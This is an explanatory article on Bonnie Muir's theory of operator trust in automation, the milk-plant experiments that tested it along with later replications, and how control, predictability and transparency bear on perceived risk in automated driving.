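# How control, predictability and transparency shape perceived risk in highly automated systems: Muir's trust research and its extension to driving

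## What do perceived risk, trust and supervisory control mean?

Perceived risk is a person's judgement or feeling of how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. With an automated machine, it seems to depend on whether people can control the machine, foresee what it will do, and see why it does it. Psychologists and engineers first studied these questions in aircraft and industrial plants, and later in cars. Much of their vocabulary comes from Bonnie Muir, who published research between 1987 and 1996 on how operators come to trust the automation they supervise.

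A driver on a motorway switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centering, which follows the lane markings. The car now steers, accelerates and brakes without her. She still picks the speed, watches the road and the car, and takes the wheel if the car starts to follow the wrong line at an exit.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes a strict definition by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. In the car, a camera measures the distance to the lane line, the computer compares it with the intended distance, a motor turns the wheel to remove the difference, and the loop repeats.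 The driver is outside this loop. She plans, chooses the settings, monitors the system, works out what has gone wrong, steps in and learns from the episode, but for long stretches she only monitors.

Unlike a passenger, the driver can also choose whether to leave the automation on or drive by hand. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, describes this choice between automatic and manual control as a main concern of trust research, and cites Muir and her colleague Neville Moray on it. Experimenters can record the choice to the second without asking the operator anything. The driver can also automate only part of the task, for example by keeping the cruise control on while steering by hand.

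### Perceived risk and actual risk

Safety engineers treat risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In the simplest version they multiply the two and add up the products for everything that can go wrong:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Suppose that lane centering loses the lane once in 1,000 trips, and that one such loss in 500 ends in an injury. The probability of injury is then one in 500,000 per trip. How safe the driver feels is not part of this calculation, but it can affect the result indirectly, because the actual risk of a supervised machine depends partly on how the person supervises it. If she feels so safe that she starts to read her phone, perhaps one loss in 50 ends in an injury, and the probability rises tenfold to one in 50,000 per trip, although the car and the road are the same.

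Perceived risk may differ from that figure. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, contrasts the probabilities of the physical sciences with the social-science view that the public judges risk intuitively. Familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe all influence that judgement. The driver may be tense in a slow queue, where a collision would dent a bumper, and at ease on an empty road just before a bend that the car cannot follow. She may also be judging the situation, such as fog or heavy traffic, more than the machine.

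### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) sorted the many definitions of trust by whether they treat it as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The most widely used definition at the time came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because she expects that party to do something that matters to her, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party".

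That last condition matters for anyone who supervises. The driver on the motorway may be using lane centering only because she can monitor and control the car. If she expects it to keep her on the road, she trusts it in Lee and See's sense. If she would still refuse to sit in the back seat while the car drove, she falls well short of the willingness that Mayer and colleagues described.

Some definitions of trust make its relation to risk hard to study. R. M. Kramer, quoted by Lee and See, described trust as "a state of perceived vulnerability or risk", which leaves little room to ask how trust affects perceived risk. Sheridan accepts actual use of automation as a measure of trust, so a driver who leaves the system on will tend to count as trusting it. Lee and See avoid both problems by using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape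 intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, and reliance, meaning what a person does with the automation, is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

The driver's trust, perceived risk and reliance can therefore combine in ways that look odd to an observer. Between two exits, she trusts the system and sees little danger, but leaves it off because the trip is too short to bother. Later, tired and searching for a road sign, she lets the car steer even though it has already wandered twice that day. In heavy rain, she may trust the car to hold its lane but think a crash quite likely because other drivers are going too fast. An observer who knew only that the system was on in the last two cases could infer little about her trust and even less about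 how much danger she saw.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can really do, an idea that Lee and See credit partly to Muir's 1987 paper. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Either can lead to the wrong kind of reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when their automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Perceived risk can likewise be called calibrated when it matches the actual risk.

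### Control, predictability and transparency

Perceived control is a person's belief that her own actions can change the outcome. The ability to intervene means that she can actually override or stop the system, in time and with means that work. A driver with her hands resting on the wheel probably believes she has control, but whether she can intervene depends on what the car does next.

Koopman's guide *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* illustrates this with response times. At best, a person starts to react to a visible problem within a fraction of a second, but reacting to a complex situation that needs thought can take tens of seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 67 metres during a two-second delay. If the car swerves suddenly, an ordinary driver may be unable to correct it, even if she firmly believes that she is in charge. A driver can also have more control than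 she feels she has, for example if she does not know that touching the brake switches the system off.

Designers also decide how much authority a person keeps. The psychologist Neville Stanton, one of twelve researchers whose views appear in Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues (2017), *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving*, compares Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Boeing pilots can override the protective layer of automation, but Airbus pilots in normal mode cannot, even by pressing harder on the controls.

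The type of problem also matters. A limitation is a known boundary of the design, such as a system not being designed to detect traffic lights. A malfunction is an unforeseen fault in hardware or software, such as a camera failing on the road. A driver can prepare for a limitation if someone has explained it clearly, though Koopman doubts that this is always practical, because few people could tell when haze becomes the "fog" in which a system no longer works. She can prepare for a malfunction only by staying attentive.

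Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the system will do next, which is different from how well the system performs. A car that drifts at every exit ramp performs badly there, but after a week its driver knows when to hold the wheel. In a hypothetical case from Koopman, a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs and runs the thousandth. This car performs far better, but its failure surprises the driver, who Koopman expects would have stopped watching for stop signs long before.

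Transparency is the degree to which a system shows the user its state, planned actions, reasons and limits. For example, a transparent dashboard displays the slow lorry ahead and announces a lane change before the car moves. Within transparency, Sheridan distinguishes showing users how and why the automation is acting from telling them what it will do next, and suggests that people who understand a system can also predict it. But people can predict a system without understanding it, as when a driver learns from months of repetition where her car will brake but not why.

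### What each level of driving automation leaves to the person

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The labels in the current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describe what the human must do more directly than the old ones did. The detailed roles in the table follow the 2021 edition.

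| Level | Who drives while the system is on | What the person must do when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking | Deal with it |
| 1 | The person, with support for steering or speed | Notice the problem and correct it at once |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the person watches the road and supervises | Notice the problem and correct it at once |
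| 3 | The system, under defined conditions | Take over after an alert, or after an evident vehicle fault |
| 4 | The system, under defined conditions | Nothing; the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop if necessary |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | Nothing; the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop if necessary |

The motorway driver is using a Level 2 system, which, Koopman stresses, is not required to warn her of a problem, so she has to notice it herself. At Level 3 she may stop watching the road but must remain able to respond. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear without watching it. If a radar sensor fails, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A burst tyre may not trigger a request, in which case she must react when she feels the car pull. At Level 4 she is a passenger while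 the system is on.

The driver's authority changes along with her duties. Up to Level 3, the system switches off immediately when she tells it to. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay doing so, and the designers may bar a passenger from taking over in an emergency if they think this lowers the risk of a crash. For safety reasons, then, a person may be least able to intervene in the most automated cars. Naiseh and colleagues describe Level 5 vehicles as having no steering wheel, but the 2021 edition allows for a Level 5 car that its owner can also drive by hand.

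The levels classify features, and one car can have several. They also describe the role the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person does, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still the driver. A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems likewise leaves responsibility with the driver, because such systems assist and do not completely take over. Koopman objects that making a person responsible does not make them able to react quickly enough. A Level 2 car may even behave much like a Level 4 test vehicle with a safety driver, in which case the main difference is who the manufacturer says is responsible.

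### What Muir studied, and what others added

Muir's work predates these levels. She studied trust, which she based on predictability, dependability and faith. She also studied intervention, that is, when operators left a process to the automation and when they took it over by hand. She did not measure perceived risk, meaning how dangerous the operators thought the process was.

Later researchers took that step, mostly in studies of cars. For their review, Naiseh and colleagues searched for publications that paired automated or autonomous vehicles with either trust or risk, and initially found 936 documents from 1980 to 2020. Trust and risk are related, since a person with nothing to lose doesn't need trust. But the driver in the rain trusted her car and still expected a crash, so applying a finding about trust to perceived risk requires separate evidence. When a paper on automated driving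 cites Muir for the claim that control or predictability makes a machine feel safer, the claim goes beyond what she measured.

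## What did Muir propose about trust in machines?

Muir started from the idea that people might come to trust a machine much as they come to trust one another. Lee and See note that Sheridan had raised this possibility in 1975. Muir built a theory on it, which she first set out in *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* (1987) and developed in the first part of *Trust in automation* (1994). The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes the 1987 paper as the first study explicitly centred on trust in automation.

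Muir's theory combines two accounts of trust between people: the sociologist Bernard Barber's account of what people expect of those they trust, and the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna's account of how trust grows between partners. Muir set these out in a table, with Barber's expectations as the rows and the psychologists' bases of trust as the columns.

### What a person expects

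Barber (1983) described three expectations. Persistence is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue, for example that objects will still fall and most people will still behave decently. Technical competence is the expectation that others can do their jobs, as when a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that others will put someone else's interests before their own when duty requires it, as when a patient expects a surgeon not to recommend a needless operation. This last expectation matters most when a person cannot judge the other's competence, as Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*. Few patients can check a surgeon's technique, so they have to rely on the surgeon's sense of duty.

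Barber's model described social relationships, and Muir applied it to machines. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), however, presents it as a model of what people expect of automation.

In a dairy, an operator might set the flow of milk at 60 litres a minute and leave a controller to hold that rate by adjusting the pump speed. She can also switch to manual and set the speed herself. Muir described the competence an operator might expect from a machine using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is routine, such as the small, constant adjustments that keep the flow steady. Rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, such as slowing the pump when the pressure passes a limit. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do about a problem nobody has met before. A simple controller manages only the first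 two, so an operator who rightly trusts it to keep the flow steady can be wrong to trust it with an unfamiliar fault.

Muir's formal definition, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) quote in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, adds the three expectations together:

Tᵢⱼ = Eᵢ(P) + Eᵢ(Cⱼ) + Eᵢ(Rⱼ)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the trust that person i has in j, which may be a person or a machine. E stands for expectation, P for persistence, C for competence and R for responsibility. P has no subscript j because it concerns the world in general, so it cannot explain why an operator trusts one pump more than another. Muir and Moray left it out of the equation they later wrote for their experiments.

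Muir also proposed a hypothetical version in which each expectation has its own weight and the expectations can interact, since a plain sum may be too simple. Suppose the operator rates one controller 10 for competence but 0 for responsibility, because it holds the flow perfectly but ignores the pressure limit. She rates another controller 5 for each. Leaving persistence aside, both score 10 in the plain sum. Adding a tenth of the product of the two ratings leaves the first controller at 10 and raises the second to 12.5. In this version, high competence compensates less for low responsibility.

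### How trust grows

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) studied how trust develops in close relationships. In their account, people first judge a partner's predictability from how consistently the partner has acted. Later, as they take risks and make themselves vulnerable, they judge the partner's dependability, which is a view of the partner's character rather than of particular acts. Finally they reach faith, which lets them feel secure about a future that past behaviour cannot guarantee.

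Muir gave each basis a counterpart in machines, which Jieun Lee (2020) summarises in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Predictability is the consistency a person sees in a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability is how far the person can count on the whole machine, as opposed to particular components. Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations, beyond what its behaviour so far can show.

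Muir worded her table generally, for any person or machine. For the pump controller, its fifteen cells come out roughly like this:

| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: physical | Milk has flowed faster whenever the pump turned faster | Flow obeys physical laws | Those laws will not change |
| Persistence: biological | Human life has survived | Human survival follows laws | Human life will survive |
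| Persistence: moral and social | Nobody at the dairy has tampered with the settings | The people there are decent | They will still be decent next year |
| Technical competence | The flow has settled at the set rate after every change | The controller as a whole is dependable | It will still be dependable in conditions it has never met |
| Fiduciary responsibility | It has always slowed the pump at the pressure limit, even when this cost output | It is the kind of controller that puts safety before output | It will do the same in an emergency that nobody has tested |

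The top three rows are background. The biological row, which closely follows Muir's wording, has almost nothing to do with pumps. An operator deciding whether to leave the controller on would mostly think about competence, and also about responsibility if something could burst.

The operator has less evidence for each successive cell in the competence row. She can check the first against the flow meter. For the second, she has to generalise from many readings to the controller as a whole, and for the third, she has to go beyond anything she has seen.

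### Why predictability should come first

Muir hypothesised that trust in an unfamiliar machine rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, the order that Rempel and colleagues had proposed for trust between partners. The order reflects what a person has had the chance to learn. After a morning at the dairy, an operator knows whether the flow settles when she changes the setting, but she may need months of different loads and minor faults to judge whether the controller is dependable. Faith comes last because it builds on both predictability and dependability.

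Researchers can test the hypothesis about which basis of trust matters most at each stage by asking operators to rate all three bases, along with their overall trust, at different times. A newcomer's overall trust should follow her rating of predictability most closely, and a veteran's should follow her rating of faith. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) describes a similar progression in an early study, where operators adapting to new technology went from trial and error to understanding and finally to certainty or faith.

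Later work sometimes confuses Muir's hypothesis with the experimental result. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write that Muir and Moray "showed" that predictability should be the best predictor of trust early on. Muir and Moray only predicted this, and their experiment found the reverse order. Jieun Lee explains the difference correctly in the body of the thesis, but the abstract gives the reversed order as Muir's 1994 model.

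### Can a machine have motives?

The last column of the table is about motives and the last row is about duty. A pump controller has neither, so these parts of the theory may not apply to machines. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) reports that some researchers conclude people can rely on technology but cannot trust it. Abbass and colleagues take a similar view. They argue that when a machine fails, people regard its manufacturer as untrustworthy, because the machine has no free will. They say people have confidence in the machine's performance, but accept that other researchers may call this a form of trust.

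One reply, set out in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, is that people trust the technology and its supplier at the same time. The operator can expect the engineers who designed the controller to have set the pressure limit for her safety and not for the dairy's output, without thinking that the controller itself cares about her. Responsibility then makes sense again, as an expectation about people. According to Jieun Lee, John Lee and Neville Moray recast Muir's three bases of trust in 1992 as performance, process and purpose. Purpose likewise concerns what the designers meant the automation to do.

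Faith needs less reinterpretation to apply to machines. Only the heading of the faith column, "in motives", implies a mind. Under competence, Muir wrote only that the person or machine will continue to be dependable in the future. An operator can expect that of a controller without assuming it has motives, just as she can expect a bridge to withstand a storm stronger than any so far.

Abbass and colleagues describe a study in which Jian and colleagues collected words related to trust and distrust and asked participants to rate them. People's idea of trust did not differ between human partners and machines. This supports using one vocabulary for both, though people may apply the same words to a colleague and a pump without believing that the pump has good intentions.

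Muir seems to have been aware of the difficulty. In Jieun Lee's copy of the table, "decently" and "good", which apply to computers as well as humans, are in quotation marks. Muir and Moray also predicted that competence would describe trust in machines better than responsibility would, and *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports that operators in their experiments did base their trust mainly on competence. The objection is therefore strongest against responsibility, which Muir and Moray expected to matter less for machines.

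### From trust to taking over

Muir wanted to explain when operators step in. The operator at the dairy watches the flow, predicts what the controller will do next and compares her prediction with what happens. Her trust affects the milk only by determining whether she leaves the controller on or, if it falls too low, switches to manual.

An operator can be confident in a prediction about a machine without trusting the machine. For example, she may be certain that a worn pump will fall short of 60 litres a minute. She then has very little trust in the pump and good reason to take over.

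Taking over is the right choice if the operator would do the job better than the controller. Abbass and colleagues, drawing on work by Dzindolet and colleagues, set out four cases. When the controller is better, an operator who trusts it relies on it and benefits, while one who distrusts it gives up that advantage, which researchers call disuse. When the controller is worse, the result is misuse if she trusts it anyway, but if she distrusts it, she rightly does the work herself.

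Muir's equation omits the operator's confidence in her own skill, which also affects whether she chooses automatic or manual control. Gao and Lee (2006), whose model Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, treat the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. An operator who rates her trust in the controller at 7 and her confidence in running the pump herself at 8 will tend to take over, even though she trusts the controller fairly well. According to work by Victor Riley that Jieun Lee cites, workload and risk may influence this choice more than trust does.

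### Calibration and the advice to designers

In her definition, Muir wrote that trust is "not necessarily isomorphic with" objective measures of the properties a person expects, meaning that the operator's trust may not match the controller's real record. Her 1987 paper was about how to make the two match. Abbass and colleagues summarize its four-part advice in full.

Muir wanted to help users better perceive how trustworthy a machine is by giving them training in how it works, data on how predictably it performs, information about its intentions, and plenty of practice with it. At the dairy, a display might show that the controller is about to cut the flow and how closely it has held the set rate over the past month.

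Muir also wanted users to be able to change their standard for what counts as trustworthy. Suppose the heater works properly as long as the flow stays within two litres a minute of the target. An operator who does not know this may see the needle moving and reject a controller that is accurate to within one litre a minute. The operator could set a more sensible standard if the display showed both the tolerance and the controller's record.

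Users should be able to decide which tasks to give to the machine. This follows from the rest of the theory, since calibrated trust is of little use to an operator who cannot act on it. If the dairy has wired the controller permanently to automatic, the operator may know exactly when it will fail and still be unable to intervene.

Finally, Muir advised finding out which expectation is wrong and correcting that one. The operator may be right to expect the controller to hold a steady flow but wrong to expect it to detect a leaking valve. If her supervisor only tells her to trust it less, she may start adjusting the pump by hand unnecessarily and still miss the leak. In 1994 Muir added that organisations should introduce new machines carefully, because early errors can create distrust that is hard to undo.

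Some of this advice has held up better than the rest. Abbass and colleagues summarise experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, but tended to reject it after using it, even when it performed better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this disuse. Practice alone can evidently make trust less well calibrated, perhaps because people notice a machine's errors more than their own. It seems to help most when users can also see how well the machine has performed.

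Calibration later became a standard idea in research on driving. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, cite Muir's 1987 paper for the idea in their study of highly automated driving. To measure calibration, researchers need to know both how much a person trusts a system and how well the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges this, but the study did not measure performance and instead asked users whether their trust matched it. That method will miss many people who trust a system too much, because they usually believe their trust is justified.

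### What the theory implies for perceived risk

Perceived risk depends on how likely a harm seems and how bad it would be, but Muir's equation has no term for how bad it would be. If one controller pumps milk and an identical one pumps chlorine, an operator who expects the same competence and responsibility from both should, according to the equation, trust them equally. She would still be right to think the chlorine line more dangerous. The theory therefore applies to perceived risk only where trust changes how likely a failure seems.

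Predictability has the clearest place in the theory, as the first of the three bases of trust. It could also make a machine feel safer, because an operator who can see trouble coming has time to act. But Muir uses the term to mean only consistency. A pump that overfills its tank at nine every morning is perfectly predictable, but anyone who has to stand beside the tank would be wrong to feel safe.

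The idea of transparency appears in Muir's advice on helping users observe a machine, not as one of the bases of trust. The word itself may come from later authors. In their summary, Abbass and colleagues use "transparent" to mean that users can see the machine's record and the level of performance it has to reach.

Some later authors treat understanding as a basis of trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite Muir for a first stage of trust in which the operator forms an accurate mental model that lets her understand and predict the system. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) groups Muir's dependability with understandability and openness, under Lee and Moray's heading of process. Muir's definition of dependability requires neither understandability nor openness, since an operator can depend on a sealed controller that nobody at the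 dairy has ever opened. Muir did recommend teaching people how automation works, but as a way to correct their trust. Citing her for the claim that understanding is itself a basis of trust goes beyond her definitions.

In Muir's proposal, the operator can take over from the machine and should be allowed to allocate tasks. Abbass and colleagues write that people who have this authority "feel in control", though that may be their wording rather than Muir's. In the theory, trust influences whether the operator takes control, but the equation has no term that makes her trust depend on having control.

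Researchers on automated driving often ask the opposite question, whether being able to take over makes a car feel less dangerous. Muir's theory doesn't cover this, but it suggests why being able to take over could affect trust and perceived risk differently. If the dairy adds a manual override to the pump, the controller is no more competent, so the operator has no new reason to trust it. She may still feel much safer, because she can now run the pump herself if the controller fails.

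## What did the milk-plant experiments find, and have they been repeated?

Muir and Moray tested the theory on a simulated milk-pasteurization plant, where operators could leave a pump on automatic or run it by hand. John Lee, a doctoral student of Moray's, then used a similar simulated plant to track how trust changed from trial to trial. About thirty years after the original experiments, Jieun Lee and colleagues recreated the simulation and reached a different conclusion about how trust develops.

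### The plant and its faults

Jieun Lee, who reprogrammed the plant for a thesis at the University of Tsukuba, describes how it works. A pump moves raw milk from the main vat to a heater, and a three-way valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized and goes to the output vat. Colder milk returns to the main vat to be heated again, while hotter milk has burned and goes to waste.

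The operator tries to produce as much pasteurized milk as possible. The heater has no automatic mode, so she sets the flow and temperature of its steam. She can run the pump manually by typing in a target flow, or set it to automatic, which matches its flow to the rate at which raw milk enters the plant. If the main vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

Muir and Moray introduced two kinds of pump fault. A control fault made the pump deliver a different flow from the one requested. A display fault made the screen show a different flow from the one delivered. Each fault could be absent, constant or variable, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Lee's program, a constant fault adds 10 per cent, and a variable control fault varies the flow randomly around the target, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent.

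Suppose the operator asks for 80 litres a second. With a constant control fault, the pump delivers 88. With a constant display fault, it delivers 80 but the screen shows 88. With both, it delivers 88 and the screen shows almost 97. Once she knows that the pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, she can ask for about 73 litres and get 80. She can't do this with a variable fault, because the next error may go the other way. A display fault doesn't change the flow unless it leads her to correct a pump that was working properly.

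The operators rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "none at all" or "not at all" to "extremely high". They judged how well they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), how much they could count on it to do its job (dependability), and how well it would cope with other states of the system in the future (faith). They also rated their overall trust in the pump and, separately, their trust in its control and in its display.

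Two of the questions, on competence and responsibility, are hard to tell apart. Operators rated the pump's competence by judging whether it worked properly and delivered the requested flow, and its responsibility by judging whether it did its task and maintained the volume in the system. Barber had used "responsibility" to mean putting another person's interests first, but the questionnaire made it a second question about performance.

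### What Muir and Moray found

Operators trusted the pump most when it had no fault, less when it had a constant fault, and least when it had a variable one. According to Lee's comparison of the studies, this order held whether the fault was in the control or the display. Perhaps constant faults reduced trust less than variable ones because operators could learn to allow for them.

*Trust in automation. Part II* reports that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the performance of the plant as a whole. Trust can therefore fall while the actual risk of a bad outcome stays the same. The drop may still be reasonable, because an operator who catches the screen misreporting the flow has learned something about how well the pump was built or maintained, and she may expect worse later.

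Operators who distrusted one function of the pump came to distrust its other function too, so a bad display also lowered their trust in the pumping. Their distrust did not spread to a separate automatic component in the same plant, or to other plants. That component was probably the three-way valve. Lee notes that Muir and Moray found no significant effects for it.

Operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it, and the correlation between trust and use was high. This correlation is easy to overinterpret, because the pump ran automatically for an average of only 11.67 per cent of the time, according to Lee's figure for the original experiment. Operators still achieved an average score of 97.3, where 100 would mean that all the milk leaving the main vat came out pasteurized. People who do that well by hand have little to gain from automation, however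 much they trust it. The correlation also doesn't show whether trust came before use. Operators filled in the questionnaire after running the plant, so leaving the pump on automatic and seeing it work may have raised their trust.

The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. John Lee likewise found that operators checked untrusted automation more often, in the fourth experiment of his 1992 dissertation on the same type of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. This is sensible, since a good pump needs less watching. But it also means that the operators who trust the pump most are the least likely to be looking at it when it fails, and they will be slower to take over.

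Muir and Moray tested the order of the three bases of trust with stepwise regression, a method that adds ratings to a prediction one at a time and keeps those that improve it. Faith was the best predictor of trust early on, dependability later, and predictability at the end. This was the reverse of the order they had hypothesized.

One possible explanation is that a beginner has seen very little of the pump, so her ratings of how far she trusts it and how well it will perform in the future may both reflect the same guess. After many runs, she can base her trust on what the pump has done.

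But the regression compares operators with one another at a single stage. Beginners who reported more faith also reported more trust, which can't show that anyone's trust grew out of faith. Lee also lists only six participants for the original study, all male engineering students, so the result at any one stage may depend on six sets of ratings.

### How trust falls and recovers

In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Moray measured trust after every trial. Operators ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual, for 60 trials over three days. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe the results, trust on a ten-point scale crept up while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed at trials 26 and 40. The pump failed for a single trial on one day and in every trial on another, according to Dekarske,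 Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, who also give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted:

Trust(t) = φ₁Trust(t−1) + A₁Performance(t) + A₁φ₂Performance(t−1) + A₂Fault(t) + A₂φ₃Fault(t−1) + a(t)

t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. φ₁ is the share of earlier trust that carries over. A₁ is the effect of the plant's output, and A₂ is the effect of a fault. φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for the previous trial's output and fault, and a(t) covers what the other terms don't explain.

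To illustrate the equation with invented values, let φ₁ = 0.6, φ₂ = φ₃ = −0.2, A₁ = 0.05 and A₂ = −1.5. Performance is the percentage of milk pasteurized, normally 80. Fault is 1 in a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. Trust starts at 8, and the pump then fails for one trial, which cuts performance to 60.

| Trial | Carried over from earlier trust | Output, this trial and last | Fault, this trial and last | Trust |
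|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 8.0 |
| During the fault | 4.8 | 2.2 | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| One trial later | 3.3 | 3.4 | +0.3 | 7.0 |
| Two trials later | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.4 |

Trust falls by 2.5 points in one trial and has not fully recovered two trials after the repair. The +0.3 is a correction and does not mean that an old fault increases trust. The 5.5 that carries over already includes the damage done by the fault, and with these values some of that damage wears off faster than trust in general does.

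If the fault continues instead and output stays at 60, trust sinks towards 3. If the operator learns to work around the fault and gets output back to 80, trust rises again but stops at 5. Something similar happened in the experiment. Jieun Lee reports that trust was lowest when the fault began and that operators regained some, but not all, of it while the fault continued, apparently as they learned to cope with the faulty pump.

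Because the equation is linear, its predictions can fall outside the trust scale. With the invented values, a lasting fault and an output of 20 per cent would send trust to −1. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) notes that such predictions need to be cut off at the ends of the scale. It also reports that a Bayesian model, in which trust levels off as a person gains experience with the same machine, predicted people's ratings significantly better than a version of Lee and Moray's equation.

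The equation's short memory seems to matter less. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), models with a longer memory did about as well as simpler ones for every participant.

Dekarske and colleagues question the ratings because Lee and Moray told their operators that they would be assessing "the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability, and by their own faith and trust in it. Those instructions may well lead operators to lower their trust ratings when output drops, so the wording could explain some of the link between trust and performance.

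Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern in a picture-recognition task. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them in 40 trials which of two pictures they had already seen. In each trial, the person chose, received a suggestion from an automated aid, chose again, learned whether the final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid. Trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded. After a failure, trust fell more when the final answer was wrong than when the person got it right despite the aid. A fault can therefore lower trust without doing harm, as Muir and Moray found, but lower it further if it does harm.

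### When operators take over

In the picture task, people's trust in the aid rose more after a correct suggestion if they had first answered wrongly themselves. How good people are at a task affects what they think of a machine that does it. Under Lee and Moray's rule, operators leave a controller on automatic when they trust it more than their own skill, and switch to manual when their self-confidence is higher. Gao and Lee's later model uses the same comparison.

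Under this rule, practice alone can change an operator's choice. If a week of practice raises her self-confidence from 60 to 90 while her trust stays at 80, she will switch from automatic to manual even though the pump hasn't changed.

John Lee tested this in his dissertation. Trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's personal bias for or against automation, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. These figures are high, but they include the biases. If an operator nearly always prefers manual control, a model that includes her bias will predict her choices well even if her ratings add little. A further experiment repeated the result with different faults, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. *The dynamics of trust* reports two other process-control experiments in which trust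 was related to how people allocated tasks, though the relation was weaker when the partner was human than when it was a machine. It therefore supports the half of the rule about trust.

A later test was less encouraging. In the second of two milk-plant studies, Jieun Lee asked operators to rate their trust in the pump and their self-confidence in each version of the plant, which gave 90 cases. The pump ran automatically for 31 per cent of the time in the 33 cases where trust was higher, and for 25 per cent in the 49 cases where self-confidence was higher. The difference was in the direction Lee and Moray predicted, but it was small, and even operators who trusted the pump more than themselves mostly ran it by hand. In 35 of the 49 cases where self-confidence was higher, operators still said they trusted the pump.

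### The replications

Jieun Lee's first study aimed to repeat the original experiment in full and hypothesised that faith would come first. Twelve male students trained for at least eight sessions each, and some needed as many as 17 before they could keep their score above 80 per cent. They then ran all nine versions of the plant four times each. Three lost control of the level in the main vat and crashed the plant, which left nine students for the analysis. Lee calculated that ten students would have given a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the original link between faith and early trust.

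For the second milk-plant study, Lee recruited twelve engineering students, six women and six men, because the original participants had been engineers. Two of the twelve crashed the plant. The other ten ran each version once instead of four times, after less training.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first study | Lee, engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 men | 12 men, 9 in the analysis | 6 women and 6 men, 10 in the analysis |
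| Runs in each version of the plant | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Average score | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 11.67% | 63.9% | 26.9% |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

Faith did not come first in either study. The next table shows what share of the differences in overall trust each rating accounted for. Values from the first study are before the slash, and those from the engineering students are after it. A value can fall below zero, presumably because of a correction for the small sample.

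| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.16 |
| First training session | 0.83 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Last training session | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.72 |
| Plant without faults | 0.69 / −0.09 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.13 |

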